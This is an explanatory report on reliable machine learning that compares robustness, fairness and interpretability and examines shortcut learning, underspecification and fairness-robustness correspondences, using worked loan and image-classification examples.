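# Reliable machine learning: how robustness, fairness and interpretability inform one another

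## What is reliable machine learning, and what do its three subfields study?

Reliable machine learning is research on making trained models behave acceptably outside the test set. A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a label or a score. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set of held-back examples similar to those it was trained on. A model can do well on this test and still fail on photographs from a different camera, make most of its mistakes on one part of the population, or reach its answers in a way that nobody can understand. Robustness research studies how to maintain performance when inputs change. Fairness research studies how outputs and errors are distributed across people. Interpretability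 research looks for methods and model properties that let people understand why a model produces an output.

### A name with a moving boundary

The name "reliable machine learning" has not always covered all three subfields. In 2016 and 2017, a series of workshops at the field's main conferences was called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". In *CfP*, the call for papers for the June 2016 workshop, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that performed well in the past will keep doing so on new inputs, or on inputs chosen by an adversary. He and his co-organisers grouped possible answers under robustness, adaptation and monitoring. Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016), for the December workshop, added value learning and awareness, meaning a system's ability to signal that its predictions are no longer dependable. The programme page for that workshop, NeurIPS's *Reliable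 Machine Learning in the Wild*, omits value learning, and ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (2017) lists only robustness, awareness and adaptation.

None of these lists includes fairness. They don't name interpretability either, although monitoring, which the organisers explained as tools for judging whether a system still performs well, comes close to it. The background was AI safety. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which co-sponsored the December meeting, later described the meeting's 29 papers as safety research. Three years later, a related workshop covered all three subfields under separate headings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), the workshop's organisers put fairness under "specification" (defining what a system is for), interpretability under "assurance" (monitoring and controlling it), and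 robustness under its own heading.

Microsoft used the name *Reliable Machine Learning* for a research project, since concluded, that combined work on stability, fairness and explanation. Microsoft argued that these goals are connected and that researchers had mostly pursued them separately. It used "stability" to mean that a model holds up when the data changes.

More recent users of the label have largely returned to the older, narrower concern. NeurIPS's 2025 workshop *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data* brought together work on distribution shift, adversarial robustness and strategic behaviour, in which people alter their own data to get a better result from an algorithm. Researchers who study large language models use the word differently. Bansal, Deng and colleagues, in *The 2nd Workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give as examples of unreliability a model whose answer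 depends on the wording of the prompt, a model that contradicts itself, and a model that states falsehoods fluently. AAAI's *Call for Papers* for a January 2026 workshop has much the same list and adds overconfidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), deals with systems that carry out tasks on their own. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and explicitly excludes deliberate attacks.

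"Trustworthy machine learning" is a related and usually broader term, though its scope varies. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) uses it to cover fairness, security, privacy, explainability and robustness, although the survey itself omits privacy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) includes privacy, as does *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025), which also includes uncertainty quantification, the study of how sure a model should be. An ICLR workshop in April 2026, *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, described the technical areas of trustworthiness as interpretability, robustness, uncertainty and safety.

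The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "reliable" in an engineer's sense. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts an international standard's definition of reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. It defines robustness separately and lists fairness and explainability, like privacy, as distinct characteristics of a trustworthy system. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) now carries a notice that it is being revised. Because the 2023 text explains fairness partly through equity, the revision could well change that entry.

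From here on, this report uses "reliable machine learning" with roughly Microsoft's scope, but replaces stability with robustness to include attacks as well as distribution shifts, and leaves out privacy. The history shows that this boundary isn't a natural one, and we need evidence to decide whether the three subfields have enough in common to justify a single name.

### Training on the average

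Most of the methods in all three subfields are corrections to one standard recipe, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. The developer collects $n$ examples, each an input $x$ with its correct label $y$, and chooses a loss function $\ell$, a number that is small when the model's output agrees with the label and large when it does not. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss:

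$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)$$

Training a model only to minimize average loss can lead it to rely on spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Liu and colleagues use the example of telling sea turtles from tortoises in photographs. Most pictures of sea turtles have a blue background because the animals live in the sea, while tortoises appear against many different backgrounds. A marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell, but the model will probably use the blue background.

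A model's average accuracy can hide its failures on a small group of examples. Suppose the background points to the right animal in 950 of 1,000 photographs and to the wrong one in the other 50, such as a turtle on sand or a tortoise against a blue wall. A model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time but wrong on all 50 misleading photographs. To detect this kind of failure, researchers divide the data into groups and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst, which is zero in this example.

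High average accuracy also doesn't single out one model. Vidal and Ferry build on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that many real tasks have several models with nearly the same accuracy that rely on different features. One may use the shell and another the water. Vidal and Ferry see this as an opportunity, because a developer can sometimes choose the more robust, fairer or simpler model without losing accuracy. But a developer who compares models only on accuracy has no reason to expect to choose that one.

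### Robustness

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test problems taken from real applications, includes one in which a model must detect whether a small patch of a tissue image contains tumour tissue. The test patches come from hospitals that supplied no training patches. Laboratories stain tissue differently, and earlier work on similar data suggests that the stain is the main thing that varies between hospitals. A model may be misled by colour differences that a pathologist would ignore, although training on patches from several hospitals gives it a chance to learn that the colour is irrelevant.

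Liu and colleagues argue that anyone who studies robustness has to specify what the model should be robust against, since no model can withstand arbitrary changes to its data. For example, a model that handles new stains may fail on images from a new scanner.

In the other main branch of robustness research somebody picks the change on purpose. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. The standard illustration, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, is a photograph of a panda. After the addition of a pattern too faint to notice, the model classifies the picture as a gibbon. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which also gives a fast way of making such inputs:

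$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the model's loss $L$ on this picture. The method keeps only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. In the 2014 experiments, one network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

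Changes too small to see can alter a neural network's answer. An explanation offered in 2014 was that neural networks behave too much like linear functions, in which small effects add up. Suppose a linear score depends on 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, which can easily be enough to change the answer.

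Adversarial training is the best-known defence: the developer trains on the worst small changes to each input that a search can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training against it. In practice the two alternate. For a photograph of a tortoise, the procedure takes several small steps uphill on the loss, pulling the picture back into $S$ whenever a step leaves it, and then adjusts the parameters as if the altered picture had been the training example all along. The objective is still an average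 over examples. What has changed is that each example now enters at its worst.

The formulation defines success precisely. If the loss is small for every change in $S$, no attack in $S$ can work. This guarantee does not cover changes outside $S$, and because the search for the worst change is only approximate, a trained network's resistance has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues' networks reached over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 46% on small colour photographs (CIFAR10) against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary inputs.

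### Fairness

Group fairness means that some statistic is equal across demographic groups, and the difficulty is choosing which statistic. In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants would repay a loan, compared with 20 in group B. In each group, the bank's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

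| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved, and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, and would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Approved in total | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

*Landseer* (2026), a study of how defences for machine-learning models combine, measures fairness by demographic parity, which requires that different groups receive the positive outcome at equal rates. The bank fails this test because it approves 50 applicants in one group and 32 in the other. Equalized odds compares people with the same true outcome, so applicants who would repay should have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so should applicants who would not. The bank passes this test by construction. It also passes on accuracy disparity, which Cresswell defines as the largest gap in accuracy between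 any two groups, because the model decides 80 out of 100 cases correctly in each group.

Rabanser and colleagues explain calibration in terms of confidence. A calibrated system should complete 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. As a fairness criterion, calibration must hold within each group, so that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, this implies that the share of approved applicants who would repay must be the same in both groups, and likewise for refused applicants. The bank falls far short of this, because approved applicants repay 80% of the time in group A but only 50% of the time in group B.

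One might hope that a better model would satisfy everything at once, but in general none can. Cresswell notes that several common definitions of group fairness are provably incompatible, and for yes-or-no decisions a little algebra is enough to see why. Write $p$ for the share of a group that would repay, $t$ for the approval rate among those who would, and $f$ for the approval rate among those who would not. Then

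$$\text{approval rate} = f + p\,(t-f), \qquad \text{repayment rate among the approved} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

Equalized odds requires $t$ and $f$ to be the same in both groups. If $p$ differs, the approval rates can then be equal only when $t = f$, meaning that the decision is unrelated to who would repay. The repayment rates among approved applicants can be equal only when $f = 0$, so that the bank never approves a bad loan, and those among refused applicants only when $t = 1$, so that it never refuses a good one. Equalized odds and calibration are therefore compatible only in a model that makes no mistakes. Demographic parity and calibration are incompatible when $p$ differs, because equal approval rates, combined with equal repayment rates among the approved and among the refused, would imply that both groups contain the same share of people who repay. These conflicts disappear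 when the groups do have equal shares. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which equality matters, since this cannot be settled by a training method.

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar outputs. For example, two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history should get nearly the same credit score even if they live in different postcodes. Equal group statistics do not guarantee this. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving the most creditworthy half of one group and a random half of the other, but then some near-identical applicants in the second group would be approved and others rejected. The weakness of individual fairness is that someone has to define "similar" by deciding which differences between people count, and much of the disagreement about fairness then becomes disagreement about that definition.

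### Interpretability

Vidal and Ferry reserve "interpretability" for models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees, and use "explainability" for techniques that explain a finished model from outside. Liu and colleagues use the words interchangeably. The broad sense of interpretability, which covers both, is more convenient for comparing it with robustness and fairness.

An attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Cresswell describes one called LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single input with a much simpler one. LIME makes many variants of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear function with few terms to the results. The weights of that function are the scores. For the turtle classifier that relies on the background, a good attribution method would put its high scores on the water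 and hardly any on the shell, and a person looking at the result would see that something was wrong. But LIME's scores describe the linear function, so they are informative only to the extent that it matches the model near that input. Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations built from outside the model, as LIME's are, can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest, that would have changed the output. For example, a borrower who was refused a loan might learn that the same application would have succeeded with $3,000 less debt. Microsoft pointed out that an adversarial example can serve as such an explanation, since it is also a minimal change that flips a prediction.

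Other methods look inside the network. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from these activations. If a probe can tell from a layer's activations in the turtle model whether a photograph contains water, then that information is present at that layer, but the probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it. One paper accepted at ICLR's 2026 workshop applies linear probes to a language model's processing of a question to predict whether the answer will be accurate.

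To use a probe, a researcher has to know beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to remove that requirement. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a much longer list of features, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of those features at zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each remaining feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. In the turtle model, one feature might be active on pictures with water and another on pictures with a domed shell. People name the features afterwards by inspecting the inputs on which each one is active, and the training doesn't guarantee that a feature will have a sensible name.

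### Transfer of a method, transfer of an improvement

When researchers claim that work in one of these subfields helps another, they may mean that a technique built for one subfield works on a problem in another (transfer of a method), or that making a model better in one respect also makes it better in another (transfer of an improvement).

Counterfactual explanations show that a technique can transfer between subfields without improving the model. An engineer adapts the search procedure that finds adversarial examples to tell refused borrowers what would have changed the decision. If the explanations are sound, the method has transferred from robustness to interpretability, but the bank's model is unchanged, and so is no more robust or fair. An improvement in robustness can also carry over to interpretability without any borrowed technique. This would happen if a developer added photographs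 of turtles on beaches so that the classifier worked in new places, and found that its attribution scores had moved from the water to the shell.

The two claims also need different evidence. To show that a method transfers, one has to run it on the new problem and compare it with the methods already used there. To show that an improvement transfers, one has to change a model in one respect, keep the rest of the set-up as fixed as possible, and measure the other property before and after. Liu and colleagues report that techniques for robustness, fairness and interpretability, mostly invented independently, converge on the same statistical language. This is a good reason to expect methods to transfer, but it is not evidence that a model which improves on one property will improve on the others.

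Cresswell documents many cases in which improving a model in one respect makes it worse in another. For example, developers can protect privacy by clipping the influence of each example on each training step and then adding noise, which limits what the model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Examples from an under-represented group tend to have the largest influence because the model does badly on them. Clipping therefore reduces their influence the most, which widens the gap in accuracy between groups. Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions and grants that helpful ones exist, so his survey cannot show how often an improvement in one respect carries over to another, only that nobody should assume it does without measuring.

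## Why would a finding in one subfield help the others?

A model used for serious decisions needs to be robust, fair and interpretable, which is the simplest reason to study the three properties together. Microsoft argued this for its Reliable Machine Learning project by considering models that lack one of them. If a fair and explainable model is unstable, its fairness and explanations may not hold on new data. If nobody can explain a stable and fair model, developers will struggle to debug or improve it. A stable, explainable model with no guarantee of fairness may be unacceptable for many applications.

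The first of these steps is almost a matter of logic. A fairness statistic describes how a model treats a particular set of people, so a bank that found equal error rates among last year's applicants does not know whether they will be equal among next year's. The rates could become unequal even if overall accuracy stayed the same. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time in each of two equally large groups could become right 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The step about explanation is more practical, since an explanation helps a developer find a fault but does not remove it. The step about fairness is a judgement about what people should accept.

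Microsoft's argument is a good reason to check all three properties before deployment, but it does not imply that improving one improves another. A car needs both brakes and headlights, yet fixing the brakes does nothing for the headlights. The argument therefore does not establish the "fundamental connections" that Microsoft believed existed between the properties.

### One search, several uses

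Microsoft used adversarial examples to illustrate the connection. Developers can train on them to make a model robust, or present them as counterfactual explanations. They can also audit a model for fairness by restricting the search for such examples to changes in protected attributes such as gender or race. Liu and colleagues illustrate the last two uses with a rejected loan applicant who has a medium income, a part-time job and a good credit score. It is useful for the applicant to learn that the model would have approved them with a full-time job. If the model would have approved the same person from a different demographic group, it may be biased, which the lender needs to know.

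Each use involves searching for a change in the input that changes the output, but the permitted changes differ. Liu and colleagues point out that attacks usually stay within changes that people cannot perceive, while explanation methods usually look for changes that people find meaningful. For example, it doesn't help a refused borrower to learn that they would have been approved if they had owed 40 cents less and been a day older. Microsoft's example therefore supports reusing the search method, but a developer who does so has to redefine the set of allowed changes. Good behaviour on one set doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. A model trained to ignore tiny changes in every number may still reverse its decision when the applicant's recorded gender changes.

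### Shortcuts as a common cause

The usual reason to expect an improvement in one subfield to help the others is that their problems may share a cause. If a single defect in a trained model produces several kinds of failure, removing it should reduce all of them. Researchers have proposed overfitting and memorisation as the shared defect, but the most developed proposal is shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning.

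One way to define a shortcut is by elimination. Of all the rules a model could follow, only some fit the training examples. Some of those also work on held-out examples from the same source, while the others have overfitted. The rules that remain include the intended solution, which keeps working when the data change in ways people consider irrelevant, and shortcuts, which do not. Both do well on an ordinary test set, so accuracy there doesn't show which one a model has learned.

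Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, but it used position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated the answer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have learned this shortcut. Whether a model learns a shortcut therefore depends on its design and training as well as on the data.

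*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes simplicity bias, a general tendency behind such results. When several cues predict the label, neural networks tend to use the ones that are easiest to fit. The validation and test data often contain the same cues, so developers see high accuracy until they use the model on data where those cues have changed or disappeared.

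Geirhos and colleagues connect shortcuts to each subfield, though not with equal confidence. The connection to distribution shift is direct, since failure under shift is part of how they define a shortcut. In one of their examples, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Hospitals had different rates of pneumonia, so the classifier predicted reasonably well, but it did much worse on X-rays from hospitals it had not seen. For adversarial examples, they claim only that shortcuts are "at least partly" responsible, arguing that the tiny changes alter patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the label.

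Geirhos and colleagues say that shortcuts cause some fairness problems but not all. Their example is a hiring tool, developed by Amazon, that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) makes the same connection more generally: a model can treat gender or race as a spurious cue and then make systematic errors on minority subgroups. The connection to interpretability is the weakest. Geirhos and colleagues expect models with fewer shortcuts to make more transparent decisions, but they do not report this as a finding.

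Liu and colleagues state a similar hypothesis in causal terms. They propose that the common problem is that models do not learn the features people want them to. In their account, the label depends only on the intended features, but the way people collected the data makes other features, such as the background of the turtle photographs, occur together with them. In a fairness problem, the other features are often demographic. Inputs and labels alone do not show which features a model should ignore, so Liu and colleagues conclude that somebody has to supply this knowledge.

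The common-cause argument has a weak point, because people may disagree about which features a model is meant to use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred features in a fairness problem need not be the causal ones. Suppose a factory closure makes borrowers in one postcode less likely to repay. An engineer who wants accurate predictions would call the postcode informative, while a fairness officer might forbid its use because most of the district's residents belong to one ethnic group. The two would then try to remove different features from the same model.

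Another, more modest reason is that reading work from other subfields could save researchers effort, even if no single cause lies behind every failure. Delzer and Bender observe that several research communities pursue the same goal under different names, including shortcut learning, distributionally robust optimisation and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals. Each community's researchers mostly cite one another.

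Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, tries to make the common cause measurable with one formula:

$$\mathcal{B} = I(\hat Y; A \mid Y)$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the model's prediction and $Y$ is the true label. $A$ can stand for a demographic group, a spurious cue or the source of the data. The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much someone who already knows the true label can learn about $A$ from the prediction. When $A$ is a demographic group, $\mathcal{B}$ is zero exactly when the model satisfies equalized odds. The definition neatly describes fairness and robustness failures together, but it does not cover interpretability.

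Mehta's experiments are less convincing. When the labels are equally common, the paper's formula equates a spurious correlation of 0.95 with a 39 to 1 imbalance between groups, yet the paper tests it against a 10 to 1 imbalance and reports agreement. The paper also reports that models trained on photographs of faces worked when applied directly to a table of data about people's incomes. It is hard to see how a network built for photographs could accept such a table.

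### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offer a different diagnosis, related to the Rashomon effect. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data, and they show that these models may behave very differently on other data.

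A simple epidemic model shows how this happens. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. A rate of 0.35 with 10 infectious days gives 0.25, and so does a rate of 0.5 with 4 infectious days. D'Amour and colleagues fitted two such pairs that matched the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

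They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the model with the best test score has to rely on the wrong cue. For example, a skin-cancer classifier relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink reflected some of the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on the test data, but the ink would be absent if the model were helping to make the diagnosis. Correcting a structural failure lowers test accuracy, while correcting one caused by underspecification need not, because training could have returned a sound model with the same test score.

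To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained many near-identical models and gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary test accuracy does not measure. Stratified tests compare performance across subgroups, as fairness researchers do, and shifted tests use data from a different distribution, as robustness researchers do. Contrastive tests, which are common in both fields, alter individual inputs and check whether the output changes when it should not.

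The stress tests revealed differences between models that performed almost identically on ordinary tests. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random training seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on standard images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In another experiment, 100 language models had to identify which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to, and their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. But the correlation between a model's gendered associations for each profession and the actual share of women in it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy.

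A third case involves both distribution shift and fairness. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genetic and demographic data, varying which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants each model used. All the models performed similarly on people from the mostly British population that supplied the training data, but their performance varied far more on people outside it. A model's performance rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135).

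The evidence on skin type is more tentative. Ten dermatology models varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall, but chance could explain much of this. The variation looked systematic for only one skin type, and D'Amour and colleagues called the analysis exploratory.

Underspecification can therefore cause both robustness and fairness failures. But the same experiments are evidence against a single scale on which models vary from sound to unsound. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested how they handled spelling mistakes, negation, word overlap and other difficulties. Scores on different stress tests were usually only weakly correlated, except for some pairs that tested the same weakness. If resistance to spelling mistakes is a poor guide to resistance to misleading word overlap, there is not much reason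 to expect it to indicate fairness. These results are weaker evidence against expecting a targeted repair to help with several failures, because a new random seed changes many things about a model at once, whereas removing a known shortcut should reduce every failure that depends on it.

### A lender that looks only at postcodes

To calculate what such a repair would achieve, suppose a lender receives 80% of its applications from group A and 20% from group B. A rule based on postcode correctly predicts repayment for 97.5% of applicants in group A but only 60% in group B. A rule based on income is right for 80% of applicants in each group. A model trained to use whichever rule is more accurate overall will use postcode, which is right for 90% of all applicants.

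| | Postcode rule | Income rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in group A | 97.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy in group B | 60% | 80% |
| Gap between groups | 37.5 points | 0 |
| Average when B is 20% of applicants | 90% | 80% |
| Average when B is 50% of applicants | 78.75% | 80% |
| Effect of changing only the postcode | Can reverse the decision | None |
| Feature named by a sound attribution method | Postcode | Income |

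The postcode rule fails in several ways. It is much less accurate for group B, and its average accuracy falls by 11.25 points if group B grows to half of all applicants. Two people with the same income and debts can receive different decisions because they live on opposite sides of a postcode boundary, and an applicant can cheat by giving a friend's address. An attribution method would reveal the problem by showing that postcode is the only feature that affects the decision.

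The accuracy gap and the fall in average accuracy are in fact the same failure measured twice. If $s$ is the share of applicants from group B, the average accuracy of the postcode rule in per cent is

$$97.5 - 37.5\,s$$

so any increase in $s$ lowers the average in proportion to the gap. Switching to income closes the gap and makes the average independent of $s$. It also stops decisions from depending on postcode.

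The income rule lowers average accuracy by 10 points at the current mix of applicants. Among 1,000 applicants, it makes 40 fewer mistakes in group B but 140 more in group A. It becomes the more accurate rule overall only when group B makes up more than about 47% of applicants. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this is a structural failure. If income had been right 90% of the time in both groups, the two rules would have been equally accurate on the lender's training data, and a developer could have chosen income without lowering average accuracy.

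Switching to the income rule leaves some problems unsolved. If incomes differ between the groups, the rule may approve them at different rates, as the hypothetical bank in the previous section did despite being equally accurate in both. With a fixed income threshold, a one-dollar difference can still change a decision, although the lender can at least verify income and defend its relevance. A recession could also weaken the link between income and repayment, and the income rule would then lose accuracy too.

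The explanation now gives a more acceptable reason, but the model is no easier to understand, since both rules use a single feature and anyone could read either one. A fairness audit of the kind Microsoft described, which changes only protected attributes, would have found nothing wrong with the postcode rule, because the rule does not take the applicant's group as an input.

### What a common cause would predict

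If shortcuts are a common cause, removing a feature on which several failures depend should reduce all of them, whereas a repair aimed at only one symptom should not help with the others. For example, the lender could close the accuracy gap while still using the shortcut, by reversing about 39% of its decisions on group A at random. Accuracy would then be 60% in both groups and would no longer vary with the mix of applicants. The model would look perfect if measured by the gap or by the fall in accuracy when that mix shifts. But it would still rely on postcode, group B would be no better off, and group A would be far worse off.

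The same argument also implies that removing a shortcut should lower test accuracy when the failure is structural, but have little or no effect on it when training could equally well have returned a model without the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary result of the second kind. Models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records relied partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health. A model trained without the time stamps performed just as well on the ordinary test data.

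Interpretability can help improve robustness and fairness indirectly. An attribution can show a developer which shortcut to remove, and removing it may make the model more robust and fair. Making a model robust or fair, however, does not ensure that people can follow its reasoning.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that when an image model fails on a particular subset of images, the cause may be one shortcut, several shortcuts, or a lack of the evidence needed for the task, and that finding the subset may not reveal which. Poor performance on one demographic group is therefore not enough to establish that fairness and robustness problems share a cause. To check, a developer would have to remove the suspected cue and measure both fairness and robustness again.

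### Failures with other causes

Wrong labels can make a model fail even when it uses no shortcuts. In *3Q* (Martineau, 2018), Aleksander Mądry described a radiologist who found widespread errors in the diagnostic labels of a large public collection of chest X-rays. A model that looks only at the lungs would still learn from the wrong diagnoses. Liu and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the labels are correct.

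Labels can also be biased against one group. Suppose loan officers labelled past applicants as good or bad risks, and wrongly marked as bad 10 of the 50 people in group B who would have repaid. A model that reproduces every label would appear perfectly accurate in both groups while refusing a fifth of group B's creditworthy applicants. Testing it in another city would not expose the fault if officers there had the same prejudice. Amazon's hiring tool may partly have had this problem, since it was trained on earlier human decisions. If those decisions favoured men, gender did predict the label, and the developers would have needed better labels as well as a model that ignored gender.

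When groups repay loans at different rates, an imperfect model cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration, whichever features it uses. This conflict between fairness criteria therefore does not come from shortcuts, and replacing postcode with income would not remove it.

Finally, a model can be accurate for good reasons and still be too complex to read. A lender's model might combine several hundred relevant facts about each applicant's finances, work equally well for both groups and remain accurate in new cities. An attribution method might confirm that every important feature is sensible. Liu and colleagues require no more than this of interpretability, since they leave out research on how a network's parts work together. But the loan officer still couldn't follow how the model combined those features. Mądry told Martineau that each prediction of a neural network arises from hundreds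 to thousands of individual nodes. Removing shortcuts gives no reason to expect fewer. By contrast, anyone can read the postcode rule, but it is wrong about two in every five applicants from group B.

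## Are group fairness and robustness to distribution shift the same problem?

The lender that looked only at postcodes had a less accurate model for one group than for another, so average accuracy fell when the mix of applicants changed. The link between fairness and robustness extends beyond this example. Researchers who study distribution shift often divide their data into environments, such as the hospitals or years it came from. They want a model to work in every environment, including those absent from the training data, and call this goal domain generalisation. Fairness researchers divide their data into demographic groups instead. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, compared the objectives of the two fields and found that many coincide if one replaces "environment" with "demographic group".

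The table below adapts theirs. In it, $e$ is an environment or a group, $\ell$ is the loss, $\hat y$ is the prediction, and $\Phi(x)$ is the representation, the internal description of the input that the model uses to make its prediction.

| Aim of training | Quantity | Name in work on shift | Name in work on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loss in every group | $\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid e]$ | Risk extrapolation | CVaR fairness |
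| Lowest loss for the worst known group | $\max_e \mathbb{E}[\ell\mid e]$ | Group DRO | Min-max fairness |
| Lowest loss on the worst nearby distribution | $\max_q \mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$ | Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) | Fairness without demographics |
| Same average label for the same representation | $\mathbb{E}[y\mid \Phi(x),e]$ | Invariant risk minimisation | Group sufficiency |
| Same predictions for the same true label | $\mathbb{E}[\hat y\mid \Phi(x),e,y]$ | Class-conditional invariance | Equalized odds |

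Creager and colleagues left the fairness entry for Group DRO empty. "Min-max fairness" comes from a later conference tutorial, *Algorithmic Fairness* (Farnadi, Liao and Creager, 2022), which describes it as compatible with DRO.

Researchers in fairness and distribution shift have borrowed methods from each other. Early work on fair representations used techniques from domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new environment using examples from it. Creager and colleagues took the idea for their distribution shift method from research on fairness when group membership isn't recorded.

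However, the correspondence holds only within each row. Group sufficiency is closely related to calibration, and an imperfect yes-or-no model can't satisfy both calibration and equalized odds when groups have different repayment rates. A bank that wants equalized odds would therefore get little help from a method in the row above it. Someone still has to choose between fairness criteria, but now does so by choosing between kinds of robustness.

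### Protecting groups that nobody has recorded

The row on nearby distributions is the most surprising, because it offers protection to groups that the developer cannot identify. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had in mind services such as speech recognition, whose operators often don't know their users' accents or ethnicity. If group $k$ makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of users and has average loss $R_k$, ordinary training minimises $\sum_k \alpha_k R_k$, in which a small group counts for little. Hashimoto and colleagues instead minimise

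$$\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell], \qquad D(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\Big(\tfrac{dQ}{dP}-1\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the data, and $Q$ is the same distribution with some examples weighted more and others less. The ratio $dQ/dP$ is an example's new weight, and the chi-squared divergence $D$ measures how far the weights are from 1. In effect, an opponent reweights the data to maximize the loss, keeping $D$ within $r$, while the developer trains the model to minimize that loss. Adversarial training has the same min-max form, but the opponent changes the inputs instead of their weights.

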